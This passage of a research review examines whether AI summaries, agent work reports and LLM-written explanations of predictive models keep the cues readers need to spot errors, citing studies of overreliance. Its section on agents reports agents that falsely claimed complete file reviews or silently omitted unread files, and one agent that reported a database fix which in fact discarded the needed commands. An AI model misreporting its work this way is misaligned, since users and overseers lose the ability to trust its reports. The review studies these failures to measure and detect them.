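Many AI products show users a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the full text. Readers might check it for signs of a mistake, such as a failed check or an abandoned approach. In a small sample, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning. No published study appears to have measured how often such summaries leave out a contradiction or failed step that would have exposed a wrong answer.

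### Agents' reports on their own work

The evidence is much better for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and editing files. When an agent finishes, it usually writes a report for the user. The source for this report is the log of what the agent did, so the agent is summarizing its own work. Because the log records every file the agent opened, researchers can measure what the report leaves out as well as what it makes up.

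In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The models could take in all the files at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%.

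A language model then compared each report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read. The table shows what the agents reported after incomplete reviews, for all twelve models together and for five of them.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
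| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |

About three quarters of Grok-4.6's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, mostly because they didn't mention the gap. A test that looked only for false statements would miss these omissions and make Grok-4.6 seem by far the most honest of these models. Claude Opus 5's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading 59% of the time, always because of false claims. Smyth and colleagues could detect both kinds of failure because they started from a list of what the agent was supposed to read.

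The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The unread files probably explain the difference, and a user who believes the false claim has no reason to open them. Telling agents to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

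False reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The count excludes omissions, so a report that left out a failed test would pass as long as the log supported everything it did include.

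Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, a developer asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but its new routine discarded every command meant to create them. The developer found out only because the same errors came back after a restart. Every case in the sample began with a user noticing something wrong, so it can't show what the undetected false claims were like.

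A model can find many false claims in a report by comparing it with the log of the preceding work, but a user who has only the report can't do this. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and its log and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. A detector built on the same model, with checks based on the kinds of false claims the researchers had found, scored 93.06%.

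The wording of a report may still help users decide when to open the log. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine of the builders' final reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users can usually believe an agent that admits a failure, and that reports of success need more checking.

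## When a language model explains another model's prediction

Many predictive models give only a number, such as a 70% risk that an applicant will default on a loan. To explain the number, developers often use an attribution method to score how much each input contributed to it, then a language model to turn the scores into prose, called a prediction narrative. The predictor is the source system and the language model is the intermediary.

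Prose explanations are easier to read than attribution scores. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) estimated that reading raw attribution output takes about 22 years of schooling, compared with 13 to 15 for narratives. Explanations can also matter legally, because the EU's AI Act provides a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of certain high-risk decisions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out that such an explanation is often a person's main way to contest the decision.

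### How SHAP scores the inputs

SHAP, the most common attribution method, takes the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a model forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from last week's use, the season and the number of public holidays. The table shows what it would forecast from only some of these inputs.

| Known inputs | Forecast (kWh) |
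|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Last week's use | 168 |
| Season | 204 |
| Holidays | 180 |
| Last week's use and season | 198 |
| Last week's use and holidays | 168 |
| Season and holidays | 210 |
| All three | 204 |

The effect of an input depends on what else the model knows. Last week's use lowers the forecast by 12 kWh on its own, but by only 6 kWh once the model knows the season. SHAP therefore averages the effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

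φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the forecast from a set of inputs S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when the model knows nothing else, 1/6 when it knows one other input and 1/3 when it knows both. The score for last week's use is

⅓(168 − 180) + ⅙(198 − 204) + ⅙(168 − 180) + ⅓(204 − 210) = −9

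The same calculation gives +30 for the season and +3 for holidays. The three scores add up to 24, the difference between the average of 180 and the forecast of 204.

The scores explain the forecast whether or not it is right. If a faulty meter recorded the wrong figure for last week, SHAP would divide the resulting forecast in the same way, and the scores would still add up.

### Sixty energy forecasts

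In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives written by language models help a reader judge another model's predictions. Their source system forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative from the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP scores and the forecaster's typical error. In an earlier study, narratives by these two models had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

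The same two models then acted as judges in five experiments, making 2,730 judgments in total. Their prompts described them as having a limited background in machine learning and statistics. The table shows the first four experiments. In each comparison, the judges had the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP scores, either with or without a narrative.

| Judge's task | Accuracy without narratives | Accuracy with narratives |
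|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with placebo narratives for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (real), 45.8% (placebo) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if its three most influential inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate how far off a forecast is after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% (narratives in the examples only) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The small drop in the first experiment seems to come from unreadable responses, which counted as wrong and were more common with narratives. Among responses with a readable confidence rating, accuracy was 46.7% without narratives and 46.5% with them.

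The results don't show that narratives are useless. In the first two experiments, the judges chose among four ranges of error, and 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in the 5–15% range. A judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges were. If the judges could barely do the task with the numbers, prose restating those numbers had little chance of helping. The study's test for a negligible effect was also inconclusive. It required a 95% probability that any effect was too small to matter, but for real narratives in the second, third and fourth experiments that probability was 13–35%.

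The placebo narratives were real narratives written for a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with a placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised the judges' confidence regardless of its content.

The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. The increase with placebos narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the two judges responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with real narratives but only 0.09 with placebos, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.09 with placebos and not at all with real ones. Still, neither judge became less confident on average when given placebos, even though comparing a placebo with the figures beside it could have revealed that they didn't match. Both judges were language models, so the result doesn't show how much people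 would rely on such explanations.

### Corrupted inputs

In the fifth experiment, the researchers replaced the household's electricity use over the previous seven weeks with false figures. For cold-season weeks, the most recent figure was about 51 kWh, some 20% below the lowest weekly use in the data. For warm-season weeks, it was about 328 kWh, some 20% above the highest. The researchers reran the forecaster and SHAP on these inputs and had the language models write new narratives. The judges then had to label each forecast reliable if its inputs looked normal, or unreliable if they looked unusual.

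The judges flagged 30.0% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 15.0% with one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narratives made the judges less able to detect unreliable forecasts. They suggest that the language models described the strange inputs as if they made sense.

The researchers didn't separate sensitivity from criterion. The following analysis is new and uses only their published results.

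| | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted forecasts flagged (hits) | 30.0% (36 of 120) | 15.0% (36 of 240) |
| Normal forecasts flagged (false alarms) | 5.0% (6 of 120) | 1.7% (4 of 240) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Criterion c | 1.08 | 1.58 |

False alarms fell along with hits, so sensitivity hardly changed. The judges mainly shifted their criterion, becoming more willing to call any forecast reliable. At the sensitivity they showed with narratives, they would have caught about 29% of corrupted forecasts if they had still flagged 5% of normal ones, as they did without narratives.

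This also explains the statistical result that Lukassen and colleagues emphasize. Narratives made the judges more accurate on normal forecasts and less accurate on corrupted ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). But a judge who simply says "reliable" more often will always do better on normal forecasts and worse on corrupted ones, so the test can't show that the narratives made the two kinds of forecast harder to tell apart.

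Rationalization may explain the data, but the narratives may also simply have been reassuring. The prompt asked the writer to explain how much confidence a lay user could place in the forecast, and the published example includes the advice "You can reasonably trust the prediction," within about 25 kWh. That forecast was for a normal week and was 33 kWh too low. The advice was based on the forecaster's average error in normal weeks, which doesn't measure how it performs on corrupted data. Lukassen and colleagues could test this explanation by removing the advice from the narratives and repeating the experiment.

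The harm is the same under either explanation. With narratives, the judges accepted 85 of every 100 corrupted forecasts instead of 70. But the likely remedy depends on which explanation is right. Less reassuring wording or an instruction to flag more forecasts might help a reader who has become too trusting.

The estimate of sensitivity is also rough, because it depends on only ten false alarms. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.65 to +0.59, so the narratives may have raised or lowered sensitivity substantially. Nearly all the flags came from DeepSeek-R1, whose d′ fell from 1.41 to 1.29 and whose c rose from 0.58 to 1.19. GPT-4o flagged only 4 of its 180 corrupted forecasts and none of the normal ones.

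The judges also saw the inputs and SHAP scores whether or not they saw a narrative, so the experiment doesn't test the more common situation in which a reader gets only the prose. Suppose the narrative for a January forecast reads, "Low electricity use in recent weeks reduced the forecast." That sentence reports the SHAP score correctly but leaves out the figure of 51 kWh. A reader who knew the household would have seen from that figure that something was wrong.

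Lukassen and colleagues meant their narratives to report the SHAP scores faithfully, and the scores correctly reflected how the forecaster had used the false inputs. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't keep errors detectable, because a narrative can report every score correctly and still present a forecast based on impossible data as an ordinary one.

### A loan explained backwards

A language model's explanation can also misreport the scores. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that predicts loan defaults and had Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, explain its predictions. The prompt listed the four most important factors and whether each raised or lowered the risk.

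In the case they examined, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% chance of default. The table shows how the narrative treated five of the factors.

| Factor | Effect on predicted risk | In the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | Raised it most | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Business venture | Lowered it | Raised it |
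| Income | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it slightly | Raised it |

The narrative gave the right level of risk, and its reasons sounded sensible. But it left out the size of the loan, which had almost three times the effect of the next factor. Suppose a clerk had mistakenly entered the applicant's income as the loan amount. The applicant would probably notice the error if told that the size of the loan was the main problem, but would have no reason to check the amount if told that the problem was age and income.

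This is one case with a small, old model, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Pratama and Tseng suggest that Phi-2 relied on common beliefs about credit, for example that business ventures are risky, when the scores indicated the opposite.

The scores themselves varied with the attribution method. Pratama and Tseng combined SHAP with a second method, LIME. Eight factors appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order, and LIME's top factor ranked eleventh in SHAP. Even a narrative that matched the combined scores exactly could therefore give reasons that depended on the choice of method.

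Accurate scores can also leave out something the applicant needs to know. An earlier default on the applicant's record ranked 16th of 17 factors, because the system relied on a loan grade that already took such defaults into account. A faithful narrative would mention the grade but probably not the default. If the record of a default was a mistake, the applicant wouldn't know to dispute it.

### Invented reasons

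Van den Bulck and colleagues measured failure rates for newer language models on 400 cases from four public datasets. In each case, a predictive model's output led to an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a loan or assigning a student to remedial classes. The decisions were hypothetical, except for the loan refusals. Five language models explained each case from the person's data and the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores.

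The researchers checked whether each narrative correctly gave the inputs' values, the direction of their effects (sign) and their order of importance (rank).

| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
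| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the sign errors, a model presented an input that favoured the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable inputs, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of these errors resemble the changes models make when summarizing claims they treat as false. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience indicates stability.

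Other errors seem to come from the need to justify the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three main inputs favoured the student. Both Mistral models sometimes presented these inputs as weaknesses, for instance by mentioning past "challenges" when the student had never failed a class. GPT-4o-mini falsely told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, then explained why this counted against them.

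The invented reasons hid the odd fact that a student could be assigned to remedial classes despite being very likely to pass. This could happen because the researchers had set the threshold for assignment at a predicted 10% risk of failure, so that enough students would fall above it. If a faithful narrative had said that all the main factors were favourable, the student might have asked why they were assigned to remedial classes. An invented weakness looks like a reason for the decision, so the student may not ask.

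These errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important input right for 70% of men but only 37% of women, because more of the women had one to five years of experience. Withholding gender from the language model can't fix an error caused by another input.

### Automatic checks of rank, sign and value

A program can find many of these mistakes before anyone reads the narrative by comparing it with the SHAP scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a check with two steps. First, a language model reads the narrative and records the rank, sign and value the narrative gives for each input. An ordinary program then compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, such as the wrong sign for a student's alcohol consumption. The model that wrote the narrative uses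 the report to revise it.

In a study by He and Martens, about 30 of 100 narratives initially failed the check. After two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 3 failed. But when they added another model to improve coherence, 28 failed after the same number of rounds, and the share of correct ranks fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. To make the text flow, the added model suggested grouping similar inputs, which changed their apparent order of importance. It could also suggest reversing an effect that went against common sense.

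The check is sometimes wrong. Words such as "slightly" and "minor" don't clearly rank one input above another, so the model that reads the narrative may report an error that isn't there. Van den Bulck and colleagues, who used a similar method, manually checked 100 narratives and found that their model had read 94 entirely correctly.

Pratama and Tseng propose slightly different checks, which require a narrative to mention only inputs that were in the prompt, give each the right direction, and include the most important one. Any one of these would have rejected their loan narrative. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, instead measures how much of the total SHAP score the mentioned inputs account for. The system's narratives covered 94.2%.

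A second language model can also judge the whole narrative, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. Mermigkis and colleagues tested this on 940 narratives, of which 209 were wrong. Qwen3-30B rejected 182 of the wrong narratives and 18 of the 731 right ones. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rejected 9 of the wrong narratives and 23 of the right ones, which is barely better than chance.

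All these checks compare the narrative with the attribution scores or the data behind them, and none tests whether the prediction is right. They can also pass a narrative that has lost an error cue. He and Martens' method counts an input's value as correct if the narrative gives no value. A narrative that replaced "51 kWh" with "low electricity use" would therefore pass, even though it omitted the one figure that could have exposed the corrupted data.

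Catching such a case requires comparing the inputs with the data the forecaster was trained on. Lukassen and colleagues recommend making this comparison outside the language model and showing any warning before the narrative, so that the model cannot explain it away.

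## Why readers miss errors in fluent text

An error cue that survives rewriting is useful only if the reader acts on it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output. Many researchers hoped explanations would reduce overreliance, because readers who could see the AI's reasons would notice when those reasons made no sense.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this hope with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much better at the task than they were. In one, people working alone identified deceptive reviews 51% of the time, and the AI 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will raise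 their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT.

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer were right 88% of the time. Average accuracy hardly changed because these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened on LSAT questions, where the explanations were written by people.

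Few participants reported using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among those who mentioned using the explanations at all, the share was 17% on the reviews and 2% on the LSAT. About 30% on the reviews said the highlighted words helped them read faster.

Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved people's accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognize those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to trust the AI less.

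A more recent experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), had a similar result. People who saw only a prediction followed it more often when it was right. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. Participants also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so spending more time on a text doesn't necessarily mean checking it.

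### Explanations that a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the reader check whether the answer is right.

Their argument begins with a reader who cannot check an answer. This reader can either trust it or ignore it and solve the problem alone. Neither policy makes the reader and the AI together more accurate than whichever of them is more accurate alone.

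Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, however. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The reader accepts the answer if the path works and has to solve the maze only if it doesn't. If the AI is right with probability a, the reader alone is right with probability h, and the check is perfect, the two together are right with probability

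a + (1 − a)h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time still raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 82%. This assumes that the reader is also 80% accurate on the problems the AI gets wrong.

The next premise is that most explanations don't allow such a check, because they describe what influenced the model. Suppose a film review praises the special effects at length but ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately describe the model's reasoning, but they don't reveal that the label is wrong. A model can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the reader to reject the answer. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted biography settles where Einstein was born.

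Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely help with tasks such as predicting reoffending or judging reviews, citing 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people with the AI also did better than either alone when there were no explanations.

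This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were available. They also classed the LSAT explanations as uncheckable, which a later experiment calls into question.

In the maze example, if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit does little to show that it is the right answer. Fok and Weld predict that readers would do better with the shortest path to every exit. For a single decision, they consider such evidence more important than faithfulness to the model's reasoning. A justification that the model invented afterwards can still help if the reader can verify it.

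### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. In about three quarters of cases, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. The d′ values below are calculated from the rates at which participants reported errors.

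| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Sensitivity d′ | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, perhaps because a reader has to know what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to count its absence as an error. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had written without planted errors, omissions were the most common fault.

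People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed an error rated the system 1.99 on average. The errors therefore seem to have caused little doubt in people who didn't notice them. However, the researchers couldn't assign people to miss an error, and those who already trusted the system may have read less critically.

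The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by using words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, but their trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses the detection of errors. But their figures don't show whether it made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning (sensitivity) or only less ready to report an error (criterion). The three rates for tone average 46%, while participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases, so the rates for tone must include cases with sound reasoning. Confident wording made people less ready to report an error, but it may also have reduced false alarms. An intermediary that changes "may" to "is" could still do harm both by removing a cue and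 by making readers less inclined to question the rest.

### Longer answers

A longer answer may give readers more to check, or more to reassure them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers by GPT-5. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could find the error from the text alone.

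| Length of wrong answer | Estimated chance of catching the error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give readers enough reasoning to work with, but not too much. But there were seven wrong answers divided among three groups, so one or two easy questions could have produced the difference. The researchers also didn't write the same answer at different lengths. All the answers had between 42 and 150 words, so even the "long" ones were shorter than many AI reports.

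The experiment is better evidence that readers can miss a plain contradiction. Some participants noticed it, and one commented on "a switch at the end". But others seem to have trusted the reasoning and accepted a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

### Passages, explanations and evidence

Giving readers the material behind an answer should make the answer easier to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only a model's explanation of the answer.

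The average accuracy and acceptance rates are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. Let A be the share of answers accepted, C the share of correct judgments and b the share of wrong answers accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, A − C = 0.6b − 0.3, which gives b. The last four rows of the table use this calculation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
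| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion c | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with the model's explanation accepted well over half of the wrong answers. As with the judges of energy forecasts, the main change was in the criterion, since people with an explanation needed much more reason to call an answer wrong.

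They had some grounds for this, because the instructions told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Those warnings may have helped keep sensitivity from falling. The averages may also hide a real loss on harder items. For answers that required a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation.

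Irons and colleagues distinguish automation that fetches information from automation that recommends a decision. The three paragraphs saved readers time and left the conclusion to them. But they made participants somewhat too suspicious, possibly because participants rejected answers that the paragraphs didn't fully cover.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examines how people judge an AI's verdicts when they have both an explanation and the evidence. The 208 participants saw verdicts on eight factual claims, four of which the AI got wrong. For each claim, they could open two evidence documents beside the verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third no real explanation.

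Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. These rates didn't differ significantly between the groups, so neither explanation clearly increased overreliance. Easy access to evidence may be the reason, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

The explanations seemed to reduce how much of the evidence people looked at. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less. Yet opening more documents didn't lead to fewer mistakes in the group without explanations. Some participants who received explanations said that comparing these with the evidence helped them find faults in the AI's logic.

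The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility. An intermediary could unintentionally make a weak claim seem more credible by adding precise figures to it.

### When explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear benefit from explanations. In the study, 80 science and engineering students answered ten LSAT questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. Each group of 20 students received a different kind of support. The study measured recovery, the share of wrong predictions for which the student chose the right answer instead.

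| Shown to the student | Agreement with right predictions | Recovery from wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, students recovered from 38 of 80 wrong predictions instead of 22, and they also agreed with right predictions more often. More trust alone would have lowered recovery, so the explanations must have helped them work out which answers were right. They were the only group to do better than the AI's own 60% accuracy.

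They still failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions. The groups were also small, and the difference in recovery between model and expert explanations was only nine cases, which could be chance.

Cohen and colleagues didn't find the same benefit on RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Students who had a model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, although the differences weren't significant. In a smaller test, 27 students first solved the puzzles alone, then saw a prediction, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation, but only the explanation raised their confidence.

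The contrast between the LSAT and visual puzzle tasks may be partly due to how easily students can check an explanation against the question. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare an explanation with the passage. With a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the explanation back into shapes. But this can't be the whole reason explanations helped, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and the explanations in that study made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

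Another possible reason is that the students were better than online workers at following a written argument. But the students found their questions hard and answered only 48.5% correctly, even with the AI's prediction. Bansal and colleagues' participants had scored 67% without help on a different selection of LSAT questions. Skill also didn't guarantee that students benefited in Zhu and colleagues' test of mathematics explanations.

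A third difference is whether the explanation recommends an answer. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each answer choice related to the argument, so a student could compare a wrong prediction with the right answer. For the RAVEN puzzles, they asked a model to explain only the choice it thought best. The two tasks therefore differed both in whether they were visual and in what the explanations covered.

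Bansal and colleagues had also tried explaining the AI's top two answers. This made people less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but not significantly more accurate. Their LSAT explanations were arguments for each answer, including wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 had a more neutral task and may have pointed out what was wrong with some answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations. High-school graduates judged AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The acceptance rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

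| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| A case for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw both sides. Those who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones about as well, with a d′ of about 0.58 compared with 0.54 for both sides, and differed mainly in accepting more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing both sides was the only format that truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so even the gain over showing nothing could be chance.

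The summary is especially relevant here because a second model wrote it. People who saw it judged slightly less accurately than those who saw the full reasoning. That would fit with the summary having lost some useful cues, but this difference is also too small to rely on.

The full reasoning or its summary seemed most useful on problems participants found familiar, while the two-sided explanations helped most when participants doubted they could solve the problem. An explanation that covers the alternative answers is therefore the best-supported choice for readers who can't check the answer themselves. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same readers the same LSAT questions and changing only how many answers the explanation covers.

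### Readers who can't see an error and readers who don't look

Some readers accept a wrong answer because they have no means of finding the error, while others could find it but don't look. The detection rate is equally low in both cases, but the two groups need different help.

The graduates judging entrance-exam answers mostly had no way to find the errors, and neither did people who had only a model's explanation of an article, unless the explanation itself revealed the error. Telling such readers to be more careful would make them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. They need more information, such as the relevant passage, a reference value or a comparison with other answers, or they need to pass the decision to someone with more expertise. People given retrieved paragraphs caught about twice as many errors as people given a model's explanation, but they also rejected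 more right answers.

Friedman and colleagues' participants could have caught the error from the text alone, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning directly above it. Such lapses may be more common with dense material. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a mainly qualitative study, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface features as tasks became denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

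Putting the evidence closer at hand may help readers who don't look at it. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to sources 10–28% of the time. When the documents were in the same window as the AI's verdict, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. People who were given an explanation opened fewer documents, so showing the evidence before the explanation might also help, but the experiment didn't test the order.

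Asking readers whether a text contains an error may not be enough to make them notice it. Park and colleagues asked every participant this question, and most still didn't notice the missing steps. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers excluded the fastest responses.

Readers may catch more errors when told what kinds to look for. When Park and colleagues used models as readers, the models found 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the possible types of error. False alarms on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. The models could therefore detect many of the errors they had missed under the general prompt. With a prompt about missing steps alone, they found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The researchers didn't test these prompts on people.

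The same approach could help a designer find out why readers miss an error. Suppose a nurse accepts the 3,500 mg dose from the earlier example. If she catches the mistake when asked to check the multiplication, she needs a prompt to check it. But if the note no longer gives the figures, a prompt won't help until someone restores them.

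## Rewriting that makes errors easier to find

Some readers could find an error but don't look for it. A better layout might help them, even if it adds no information.

### Interactive layouts

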